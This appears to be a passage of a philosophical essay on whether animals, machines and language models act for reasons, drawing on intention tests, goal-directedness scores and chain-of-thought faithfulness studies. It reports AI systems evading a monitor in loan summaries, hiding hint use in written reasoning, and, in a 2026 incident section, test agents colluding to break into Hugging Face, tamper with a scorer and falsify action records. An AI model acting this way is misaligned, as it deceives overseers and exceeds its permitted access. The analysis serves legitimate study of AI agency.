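- A user thinks he is having a heart attack and asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When he adds that an ambulance is already on its way, it advises him to chew an aspirin if he isn't allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it intended him to get medical help.
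- They tell GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it responds to a question about breakfast with hints about a long yellow fruit. If the user has already suggested a banana, it simply agrees. If he has suggested an apple, it goes on hinting.
- They then tell it that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first hints at monkeys, and once he has said the word, it moves on to the banana.

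These are single conversations, so they illustrate the method but don't measure how often GPT-4 would respond this way. The apple is a useful control because it shows that mentioning a fruit isn't enough to stop the hints.

In another example, the test gives a strange result. A user asks GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it does. When he adds that he already knows how to make C-4, it refuses. Its behaviour changes when we guarantee that he knows, which seems to imply that it translated the instructions *in order to* teach him to make explosives.

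Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the purpose of the instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case the example is like that of Louis and the pedestrian. Or it may have recognised their purpose all along, and the user's new sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. If so, they think it may have taught the user intentionally.

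In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. We could test this by having the user say that he *doesn't* know how to make C-4. If GPT-4 still refused, then mentioning C-4 caused the refusal, and the original test gave us no evidence about whether GPT-4 wanted him to know. This problem doesn't arise in the same way when we give a rat free food, but it affects any system that we can influence only by giving it text, because every guarantee is also a new piece of information.

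Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts to enough different tasks for their theorem to apply approximately. They also say it is unclear how far language models use a causal model in the way the theorem requires.

### Measuring how far a system pursues a goal

Some researchers score how goal-directed a system is instead of giving a yes or no. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) base their score on Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares two predictions of the system's choices. One treats every option as equally likely. The other assumes that the system pursues the goal with some level of skill but is otherwise as random as possible, and we choose the level of skill that predicts best. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese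 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability we gave to its actual choice is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 if we assume that it pursues the cheese, and ln 0.5 = −0.69 if we treat both directions as equally likely. The difference, 0.19, is its score. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, one that chooses at random scores 0, and any system scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a high score shows only that the mouse's success or failure is unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could give such a mouse a negative score.

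Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, want to know after an accident whether a machine was trying to cause it. Their intention quotient is

(actual probability − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

where each probability is the chance of the accident under some policy. If the car's policy gives a 70% chance of a collision, and other policies could have made it anywhere from 10% to 90%, the quotient is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The gap of 0.8 is the scope of agency, and when it is small, the car had too little influence for us to conclude much. In their simulation, a car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. The quotient is 0.73, but the scope is only 0.18. They therefore vary the slipperiness, the view and how cautious the pedestrian is. Over 21 scenarios, including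 the original, the quotient averages 0.84 and the scope reaches 0.50, which meets their thresholds for evidence of intention. In a comparison of three cars, this one ends up with a quotient of 0.86, another stays undecided at 0.53 after 100 scenarios, and the third gets 0.14. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes the same kind of analysis for working out who is responsible when autonomous systems cause unintended harm.

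We can't tell from either number what the system was trying to achieve. A car that aims only to arrive early and gives no weight to pedestrians could also have a high intention quotient. If it were guaranteed to hit the pedestrian whether or not it braked, it would still have no reason to brake, so on Ward's definition the collision is a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the agent believes, so they claim only incomplete evidence of intention.

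Similarly, the lever machine with only a memory link presses nine times in ten, which gives it a goal-directedness score of about 0.37 for food, higher than the mouse's 0.19, even though the machine keeps pressing when the food is worthless and when it is free. If the lever breaks, the score drops to 0 because pressing no longer affects whether food comes, even though the machine itself hasn't changed.

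### Are goals in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. On Dennett's account, several interpretations of a system can be equally good if they all predict it well. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that anyone who accepts this can't also claim to be measuring a goal the system has independently of how we interpret it. A high score shows only that a certain model fits, and the measurements "cannot be said to track goals".

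They support this with variations on the mouse and the cheese. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse searching for it gets the same score as one wandering about. If we replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, whether the mouse counts as pursuing the hole depends on how we set up the model. Even if a mouse reliably goes to the cheese, we don't know whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If we add another mouse, each may have to predict what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

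Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about finding goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is because networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that we can't recognise it from the weights. But the networks only sorted points into two groups, so the experiment is weak evidence about systems that pursue something over many steps. It also doesn't undermine the Sokoban experiments, in which researchers looked for plans in a single network's activity while it played and changed its route by altering those plans.

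Ward's definition handles several of these cases better than the scores do. Guaranteeing that the mouse will fall into the black hole doesn't change what it does, so by this definition it doesn't intend to fall in. If we give cheese to the mouse in the empty maze and it stops searching, that is good evidence that it was looking for cheese. The behavioural definition doesn't cover this case, because it includes only outcomes that actually happen, but the subjective one can include cheese that the mouse wrongly believes is there. With two mice, we can still give one of them cheese and see whether it leaves the race, even if we can't calculate their best strategies.

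Experiments can also partly settle exactly what the mouse wants. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether it would go for a different kind of cheese, or for cheese it could only eat later. They mean to show how unclear the goal is, but we could test both cases. If a mouse full of bread ignores the cheese, it probably wanted to stop being hungry.

They are right that we can't remove all the uncertainty this way. The experimenter chooses which outcomes to distinguish and can never cover them all. Some outcomes always occur together, so no experiment can separate them. McGregor and colleagues give the example of believing that there are seven biscuits in a jar versus believing that the square of their number is 49. And if the mouse keeps running after we give it cheese, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem returns, because the mouse may have wanted the cheese and failed to realise that it could stop.

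But it doesn't follow that the answer is up to us, because we choose only which outcome to guarantee, not whether the mouse stops. Dennett similarly says that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance but not how well it works. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in suitable settings if researchers are open about their assumptions, which is compatible with this. Their criticism works best against scores calculated from a record of what a system did, because the memory machine's 0.37 reflects only how well a model fits, not what the machine is trying to achieve.

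In the earlier example, the designer measures food by the weight of the tray. If the tray gets heavier in training only when food arrives, we couldn't tell from the record of the machine's presses whether it is trying to get food or a heavy tray, and it would get the same score for both. But we could put a stone in the tray and see whether the machine stops pressing.

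## Must a system be able to state its reasons, and can language models do it?

We can usually find out why a person is doing something by asking, but to find out why a rat is pressing a lever, we have to run experiments. Some philosophers think this difference shows that only creatures like us act for reasons, because acting for a reason involves understanding it as a reason. Language models complicate this argument, since they can produce a reason on request for almost anything they do.

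### Grasping a reason as a reason

Davidson held that a creature without language has no beliefs, and so no reasons. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he imagines believing there is a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and finding no coin. He thinks his surprise involves noticing a contrast between what he believed and how things are, which requires the concept of a belief as something that can be false. He thought a creature could acquire this concept only by communicating with others about a shared world.

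On this view, neither a rat nor a lever machine has reasons. When a press brings no food, the estimating machine lowers its estimate from 8/10 to 8/11, but it does not recognize that its earlier estimate was wrong. A critic can reply that belief requires only the ability to correct mistakes, not the ability to think about them.

Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, keeps the demand for understanding but applies it to only some actions. Suppose we start running when we see the last bus about to leave. Often we don't think that we could reach it in time, or that the driver might see us and wait. We just don't want to miss it. There are reasons why we run, but we aren't aware of them as reasons. Butterfill calls such actions "information-based but unreflective".

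Butterfill separates the two kinds of action by asking what makes a consideration someone's reason. In his example, Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. Sarah likes lilies, but she also likes getting flowers of any kind, and either fact would justify buying them. The philosophers Butterfill calls Mentalists say that Ashwin's state of mind determines which fact is his reason. Those he calls Teleologists say that it depends on how the action normally achieves its purpose. On their view, if buying lilies has worked in the past because people liked lilies, then Sarah's liking them is Ashwin's reason, whether or not he thinks about it.

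Butterfill argues that Mentalists need more than a belief that causes the action. In one example, Richard wants a subordinate to think well of him. He does her favours because he believes she is rich, but he also believes that favours don't impress rich people. Her wealth helps cause what he does, but it isn't his reason, because he doesn't see how it could justify the favours. The case suggests one answer to Davidson's problem of what it takes for a belief to cause an action "in the right way".

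The Teleologists have trouble explaining Tom's behavior when he overtakes recklessly to impress Ayesha, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. He is being irrational by his own standard, but we can't describe that if his reasons are only the conditions under which his action would normally succeed. Butterfill concludes that the Mentalists are right about actions like Tom's and the Teleologists are right about unreflective ones.

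Butterfill's main example of unreflective action is a rat that learns to press a lever for sugar solution and later becomes averse to the solution. The rat presses as vigorously as before until some solution arrives, and then it stops. Butterfill thinks it was pursuing something it didn't yet know it disliked. His version of the case is weak, because a rat acting purely from habit would also stop once pressing brought something nasty. Hurley reports a better version, in which rats taste the solution again after the illness that made them averse to it, but before the test. These rats press less, so their pressing must draw on what they learned from the taste.

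The estimating machine could at most be classed with the rat. The fact that food usually follows a press is a condition for the pressing to succeed, so it can be a reason in the Teleologist's sense. But the machine only multiplies, subtracts and presses, and nothing in it corresponds to seeing that the odds favour pressing.

### Hurley's islands of reason

Hurley argues that an animal can have its own reasons even if it isn't conscious of them and has no general concepts. On her account, it must be able to combine ends and means flexibly, by trying different ways of getting the same thing and using the same behaviour for different ends. It must also be able to make mistakes.

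Thermostats show why the second condition matters. If a thermostat keeps a room at 18 degrees, its dispositions alone don't settle whether it is failing to reach 20 or succeeding at 18. Hurley thinks a more complex system can make real mistakes if its history or surroundings also give it a function. She admits she has no conclusive argument for this, but points out that philosophers have the same difficulty explaining how a person who speaks a language can misapply a rule.

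These conditions allow for reasons that work only in certain situations. A monkey might see that A dominates B and B dominates C, and infer that A dominates C, yet be unable to draw the same kind of conclusion about which tree has the most fruit. Hurley calls this an island of practical rationality.

The experimenter Sarah Boysen offered a chimpanzee named Sheba two dishes of sweets. Another chimp got the sweets in whichever dish Sheba pointed to, and Sheba got the rest. She kept pointing to the larger amount. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals that Sheba already understood, Sheba immediately began choosing the smaller number well over half the time. When Boysen brought back the sweets, Sheba returned to choosing the larger amount.

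Perhaps Sheba understood the rule all along but couldn't stop herself from pointing at a big pile of sweets. In a later experiment, Boysen's group had five chimps choose between a dish of sweets and a numeral. If the sweets were irresistible, the chimps should have done badly, but three of the five did as well as when they chose between two numerals. Hurley thinks this favours her view that the symbols made the reason available, though she doesn't consider the question settled.

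The estimating machine has a little of this flexibility, because it can combine the same 0.8 with any value for food. Hurley would probably still put it close to the thermostat. The agents that Pazem and colleagues built are more flexible, since they can use one set of predictions to pursue whichever observation the researchers choose. None of these agents can say anything about what it is doing, but Hurley doesn't require that.

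### What a next-word probability is about

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. To produce a sentence, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The first stage of training uses existing text and adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 3.0 when p is 0.05.

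A language model's probabilities measure how likely each word is to come next, which can differ from how likely the resulting statement is to be true. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.1. If we put "Many tourists wrongly think that" in front, "Sydney" might rise to 0.8, and a model with perfect information about Australia should make the same change. Without those added words, the remaining 0.2 needn't reflect doubt about the capital, because some of it will go to words like "a", which could begin "a planned city called Canberra".

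During training, the 0.7 is still an estimate of how often text like this continues with "Canberra", and it can be wrong, much as the lever machine's 0.8 can be wrong about the lever. When the model is writing, though, the same number sets how often it produces the word. It is then a policy, like the memory machine's tendency to press nine times in ten. Saying that the model wrote "Canberra" because the probability was 0.7 shows that the word was likely to appear, but gives no reason in favour of writing it.

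The estimate might be the model's reason if the model wants to continue the text as its author would, but we would first need evidence of that desire. The training procedure doesn't provide that evidence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare inferring such a desire from training to saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. Evolution selected animals for fitness, but animals don't particularly think about it.

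### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers usually go on to train a language model with rewards for replies that people or automatic checks rate highly. One common method also penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. The ideal result is

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model guesses the answer to a hard question 80% of the time and admits that it doesn't know 20% of the time. Guessing earns 0, admitting ignorance earns 1, and β is 0.5. Admitting ignorance now has a weight of 0.2 × e² = 1.48, against 0.8 for guessing, so its probability rises to 1.48/2.28, or about 0.65.

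The 0.65 mixes the reward with the old estimate of how often people admit ignorance in the training text. We can't recover either from it, just as we can't tell from a projective simulation weight how often food came or how much it was worth. So this training makes the output probability even less like a belief.

Training with rewards can also give us better grounds for looking for beliefs and goals elsewhere in the system. If a model gets a reward only when it finishes a long programming task, it has to learn early steps that make later ones possible, which is the kind of learning Butlin requires for agency. A model that only learns to predict text gets the right answer after every token, like the picture sorter he doesn't count as an agent.

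### What the network represents inside

A network's internal states can carry information that its output probabilities don't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses a small model that Li and colleagues trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave the model the rules or a picture of the board, but it developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the model's behaviour changed.

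If the model gives each of ten legal moves a probability of 0.1, that number describes what the model tends to output. An internal state that represents a black disc on a certain square, however, is about the board, can be wrong, and helps determine the output. That state is therefore the best candidate in this model for the belief half of a reason.

Freire and colleagues warn against concluding too much from such findings. Researchers can often read information out of a network that the network itself doesn't use, and two networks can have similar internal patterns while responding to different properties of their input. The Othello researchers addressed the first problem by intervening on the network's internal representations, as Bush and colleagues did with Sokoban. But finding that a model represents the board doesn't establish whether it wants to win or has any wants at all.

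### Do language models believe and want things?

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), suggest that we treat a chatbot as playing a character. Their example is twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A chatbot can answer each question without having settled on an object. If we ask it to reveal the object and then rerun that last step, it may name a different one that also fits its earlier answers. A person who did this would be cheating, but the chatbot still had several possible characters to play, each with a different object in mind.

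On this view, when a chatbot writes "I think", the thought belongs to the character it is playing. The view is a useful warning against taking the chatbot's word for what it believes. It is less helpful when the same character appears in nearly every conversation and makes decisions that we can predict from its apparent beliefs. Dennett would then ask what more there is to having the beliefs. Shanahan and his co-authors acknowledge that a system playing a dangerous character can do real harm if it can send emails or use a bank account.

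Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein divide the question in two in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They first ask whether language models have internal representations of the world. Drawing on several philosophical theories of representation, they argue that the models do, partly because of experiments like the one with Othello. They then ask whether the models have stable dispositions to act in ways that would satisfy some set of desires, and find the evidence inconclusive. Desires seem to be the right thing to doubt, since a belief gives a system a reason to act only if the belief serves some aim.

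In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They think we should start from the observation that it answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than from how it works or a theory of what minds are. In their view, answering a question normally involves knowing something, knowing involves believing, and acting involves intending. If a critic says that ChatGPT can't have beliefs because it has no body or makes silly mistakes, they reply that we wouldn't apply that standard to people.

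The first step is the weak point. Someone who doubts that ChatGPT has beliefs will also doubt that it "answers" questions in the sense that implies knowledge, and will say that it only produces text we can use as an answer. Freire and colleagues add that long, convincing conversations may only strengthen our tendency to see a mind where there isn't one. People saw a mind even in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

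Freire and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality we attribute to them. They reach this conclusion partly by treating Dennett's intentional stance as a useful strategy that implies nothing about what a system is really like. Dennett later held a stronger view, and anyone who shares it will want to know how well the stance predicts what language models do.

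Smith and colleagues accept Dennett's criterion but find it hard to apply. If we know two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. We can assume that an animal wants food or safety and then infer its beliefs from what it does, but we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the desires of a language model.

A model's beliefs also seem to change with the prompt. If a model contradicts what it said in another conversation, it may be lying, it may be playing a part, or the new prompt may have changed what it believes. Hurley's islands help somewhat, because a reason can be real without being available in every context. But Sheba was fairly consistent within one context, making the better choice much more often than chance when she faced numerals. If small changes in wording reverse a model's apparent belief even within one kind of task, Hurley's account gives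 little support for treating that belief as a reason.

Another difficulty is that it isn't obvious which of a chatbot's contradictory statements to believe. We can catch a person lying when her actions contradict her words, but a chatbot mostly just talks. Smith and colleagues therefore see some promise in studying models that act, such as those that write and run software.

Looking at a model's actions doesn't remove the ambiguity, though. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Its rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of the other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to hide its bias, or might just have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some people. Smith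 and colleagues expect that it was a reflex, because the training task was so narrow, but say that someone would have to investigate.

### Does the stated reason match the real one?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to be what the lever machine lacks. The written reasoning can affect the answer, because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. But a model can also write out an argument for an answer it would have given anyway.

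Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

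They also trained models in six settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time. In five of the settings, they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases, and sometimes wrote long arguments for the wrong answer instead.

These results are consistent with the models having had a reason for their answers, since a professor's opinion is a good reason to choose A. In Davidson's terms, the written argument gives a reason that the model could have had, while the hint is the reason that caused its answer. The experiment is evidence only against the idea that we can find out the model's reason by reading its written argument.

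Another group at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, traced some of the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the total and another to work out that it ends in 5. When they asked the model how it got 95, it described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. They also gave it a calculation it couldn't do, along with a suggested answer. The model worked backwards from the suggestion to find an intermediate figure that would lead to it, then presented that figure as the result of a calculation.

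The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones. The results also depend on how difficult the task is. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used hints too complicated for a model to exploit without working through them in writing. The reasoning then almost always showed that the model was using the hint. A model can use a simple hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything about it, but it may need to write out its reasoning to carry out a long plan.

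People don't reliably report their own reasons either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their behaviour often matched the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described. They concluded that people in such cases work out a plausible reason instead of introspecting.

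Claude did something close to this with its sum. It had processed many explanations of how people add, and it produced the usual one. Butterfill gives a similar example, in which Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him and has to work out afterwards why a kiss should help. She then goes on kissing him, now aware of her reason, and Butterfill thinks this awareness changes what kind of action it is.

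Human confabulation shows that a false explanation doesn't prove that an agent lacks reasons, but it doesn't follow that models understand their reasons as well as we do. People get many ordinary cases right, such as why they took an umbrella, and their explanations help to guide what they do next. Someone who says she took it because of the forecast will probably leave it at home if the forecast changes. We can check a model's explanations in the same way, by changing the factor it cites as its reason and seeing whether its behaviour changes too.

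### Why did OpenAI's agents join an attack?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Two members of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Greenblatt adds in a separate summary that the agents wanted to know this so they could trick the scorer or tamper with it.

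The direct evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every motive that each one expressed:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
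| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were working on | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

That comes to 3.7 motives per agent. When the AI systems had to pick a main one, they chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels in detail, and they say the top two motives were often hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the labelling, was also one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

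The agents' behaviour gives better support for the motive. Many of them had concluded that their tasks were impossible and had found a way to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. They could have handed in those answers and received full marks. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would check *how* they had got the answers, which OpenAI's scorer didn't do. They spent days trying to make their answers look legitimate, which makes little sense unless we attribute the false belief to them. Similarly, Desdemona's supposed betrayal explains why Othello killed her, although she never betrayed him.

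One leading agent also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. It sent other agents to look for a connection, and when they found none, it seems to have lost interest in the attack. An agent that was only following a habit or copying its neighbours probably wouldn't have stopped then.

But many of the others may have been copying their neighbours. Over 90% of the agents active in the discussion at the time joined in quickly, often taking up a role without much thought about how it would help with their own tasks. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations. An agent could have joined because the others had, and written about the scorer because they were. Its stated motive would then be like the shoppers' explanations of their choice of stockings.

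The agents worked hard on ways to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in changing their written thoughts. This is some evidence that they weren't staging their reasoning to mislead anyone who read it, though it doesn't show that the reasoning was accurate.

The transcripts also contain considerations that made no difference. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but most of them carried on. In one case, though, an agent considered emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents for their consent. One of them objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. We have much better grounds for calling that objection a reason than for calling the remarks about scope reasons, because the agent's plan changed after the objection.

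Ward's definition of intention suggests how to test the main motive. We could tell fresh copies of the agents exactly how the scorer works and see whether they still join the attack. If they did, learning about the scorer couldn't have been their only reason. But Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

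## What do reasons explain that the mechanism does not?

Suppose the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had been able to run the agents' model and follow every calculation inside it. They could have used its weights and the text in its context to work out the probability of every token each agent wrote. A sceptic would say that these calculations explain the attack completely, so the agents' interest in the scorer adds nothing to the explanation.

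The same doubt arises about the lever machine that estimates how often a press brings food. An engineer who can read its counts of 8 and 10 and follow its circuit can predict every press without mentioning beliefs or desires.

### Does the hardware leave a belief anything to do?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that it doesn't, at least if beliefs depend on physical states without being identical to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls this exclusion argument the leading objection to that view of the mind. For the lever machine, it goes like this:

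1. Some physical state of the memory chip realises the machine's belief about the lever, meaning that a chip in that state is enough for the machine to have the belief.
2. The belief isn't identical to that state, because a machine built from different parts could have the same belief.
3. The physical state, together with the rest of the hardware, is enough to cause the press.
4. If something is enough to cause an effect, nothing else causes it at the same time, except in cases like two bullets hitting a man at once.
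5. The machine's presses aren't regularly like that.
6. So the belief doesn't cause the press.

If the argument works, none of the machine's beliefs meets Davidson's requirement that a reason must cause the action. The same argument would rule out our own beliefs, because our neurons produce our actions just as the chip produces the machine's.

Randomness doesn't help. Suppose the hardware fixes only a 0.9 chance of pressing. Then

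chance of a press, given the physical state and the belief = chance of a press, given the physical state

so the belief still seems to add nothing. Philosophers say that the physical state "screens off" the belief. But if every chip that could hold the belief gives the same 0.9, the belief also screens off the physical state:

chance of a press, given the belief and the physical state = chance of a press, given the belief

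The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* credits this reply to LePore and Loewer. It also reports an objection by Antony, who argues that if no strict laws govern the mind, as Davidson held, then we could not say what a decision would cause if we took away its physical state and kept only the decision. We can say this for the lever machine, because anything that holds the same counts and follows the same program will press the lever.

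We could also reject step 2 and identify this machine's belief with this state of its chip. The belief would then cause whatever that state causes, but a machine made of gears could not have the same kind of belief. Other philosophers reject step 4 and accept both causes. They can point out that step 4 casts doubt on far more than mental causes, since a storm also depends on moving molecules, and we still say that storms sink ships.

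### Causes that make a difference

List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, argue that whether a physical cause excludes a higher-level one depends on the facts of the case. They take a cause to be something that makes a difference, meaning that the effect wouldn't have happened without the cause and would still have happened in similar circumstances where the cause was present. This is close to the interventionist idea that we find causes by changing one thing and seeing whether another changes.

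Suppose our machine moves its counts among a thousand memory locations to spread the wear, and today they are in location 417. If they hadn't been there, they would have been somewhere else and the machine would still have pressed. So the exact physical state doesn't make the difference. The belief that food is likely enough does, because the machine wouldn't have pressed if its estimate had been 0.2, and would have pressed wherever it had stored an estimate of 0.8. But if a bad connection let the circuit read only location 417, the location would matter too.

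The same test counts against the exact value of 0.8 as the explanation. If one more press had failed, the estimate would have been 0.7 and the machine would still have pressed. Whether it presses depends on whether the estimate is above 0.3. People's reasons are often like this. A woman who takes an umbrella because rain is likely would usually have taken it at 70% as well as at 80%. The exact number matters for finer choices, such as how much guaranteed food the machine would accept instead of pressing.

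*Experiments on Causal Exclusion* uses the term "downward exclusion" for the claim that the belief can exclude its own physical basis as a cause, which many philosophers find hard to accept. *Difference-Making, Closure, and Exclusion* discusses the principle that anything causally sufficient for an effect is one of its causes, which would make the state of location 417 a cause of the press too. In *Mental causation and exclusion*, Bermúdez and Cahen argue that the difference-making account doesn't help. But a belief can be a reason without being the only cause, so these objections don't rule out the belief being a reason.

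Kim's deeper worry was that the belief makes a difference only because a physical state produces the effect, which would mean the belief itself causes nothing. This exclusion argument is persuasive if causing something means physically producing it. But Raatikainen's *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation* (2018) argues that it doesn't fit well with any systematic theory of causation.

Even if the reply succeeds, it shows very little about reasons. A model-free machine's stored value of 0.5 passes the same test, and so does the thermostat state that turns on the heating. We need something else to determine which of these higher-level causes are beliefs.

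### Does a useful explanation show that there is an agent?

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) applies difference-making to AI. He says a system has free will if it acts on states such as beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and has causal control over its actions. It has causal control if those states make the difference to what it does, so that we sometimes explain its actions better by citing its goals than by citing its algorithm.

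List argues that a deterministic program can have alternatives even though its complete state fixes what it does next, because what is possible depends on the level of description. If we run the cat's network from earlier on an ordinary computer, the computer's full state determines whether remembering her owner's attention leads her to jump. But if we know only that she is remembering it, she could either jump or not, and List thinks this is the level that matters for choice.

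List suggests how we could find out whether a system has free will, though he doesn't try to settle whether any current system does. If we can explain a system's behavior well by treating it as an agent, he takes that as evidence that it really is one, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. Dennett, by contrast, sometimes defines an agent as something we can predict well from the intentional stance.

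Whether that inference is good depends on why the explanation is useful. Physicists believe in gravity because a single law covers apples, tides and planets, and has correctly predicted things nobody had yet seen. A sailor might predict squalls fairly well by judging the mood of the sea, and have no other way to predict them. Her success would be evidence of a pattern in the weather, but very weak evidence that the sea has moods.

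List's treatment of simple machines runs into this problem. He doesn't attribute free will to a chess computer, because we can describe it as a rule that takes each position to the next. He would attribute it to an AI system so complex that only explanations in terms of agency were practical. Yet researchers might later find a simple way to explain that system, without changing anything in it. List can say that only our evidence would have changed. That is consistent, but it suggests that the lack of a rival explanation was never strong evidence for agency. (He also concedes that if we need the chess computer's goal to write down the rule, we may not have got rid of the choice after all.)

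List's argument from "explainable AI" has a similar weakness. People want to know why a system refused a loan or failed to stop at a junction, and List says this gives us a reason to design systems with stable goals and beliefs. It does, but wanting such an explanation is not evidence that existing systems have them.

### Predictions that come from reasons

Better evidence would be a prediction that comes true when it could easily have failed. Attributing reasons to the estimating machine gives us several.

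Reasons let us predict what the machine will do in a situation it has never met. Suppose it can measure how stiff a lever is before pressing. If it wants food and believes that pressing usually brings food, it should still press a lever that takes twice the usual effort, since the expected benefit exceeds the effort (0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2). At three times the effort it should wait, because the result is negative (0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1). Its record of past presses doesn't contain this limit, because they were all on an ordinary lever.

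We can also predict which information would change what the machine does. If it can add another machine's results to its own, a report of twenty empty presses on the same lever should stop it, because its estimate would fall to 8/30, or about 0.27. A report that someone has painted the lever green should make no difference. We could eventually work out the same predictions from the circuit diagram, but the description by reasons lets us see straight away which information is relevant.

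The third prediction covers machines that work differently inside. One machine might count successes and failures, never calculating a probability, and press as long as seven times the successes is more than three times the failures. With 8 successes and 2 failures it presses, since 56 is more than 6. After 17 more failures it stops, since 57 is more than 56. The estimating machine stops at the same point. Anyone who attributes to both machines the belief that food is no longer likely enough can predict this without knowing about either calculation. By contrast, a machine with only a memory link might have the same chip as the estimating machine and go on pressing.

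These predictions can also fail. The machine with the sevens and threes still presses the lever that takes three times the effort, because its designer built the old effort into those numbers. Someone who thought the two machines had the same reasons would see that she was wrong.

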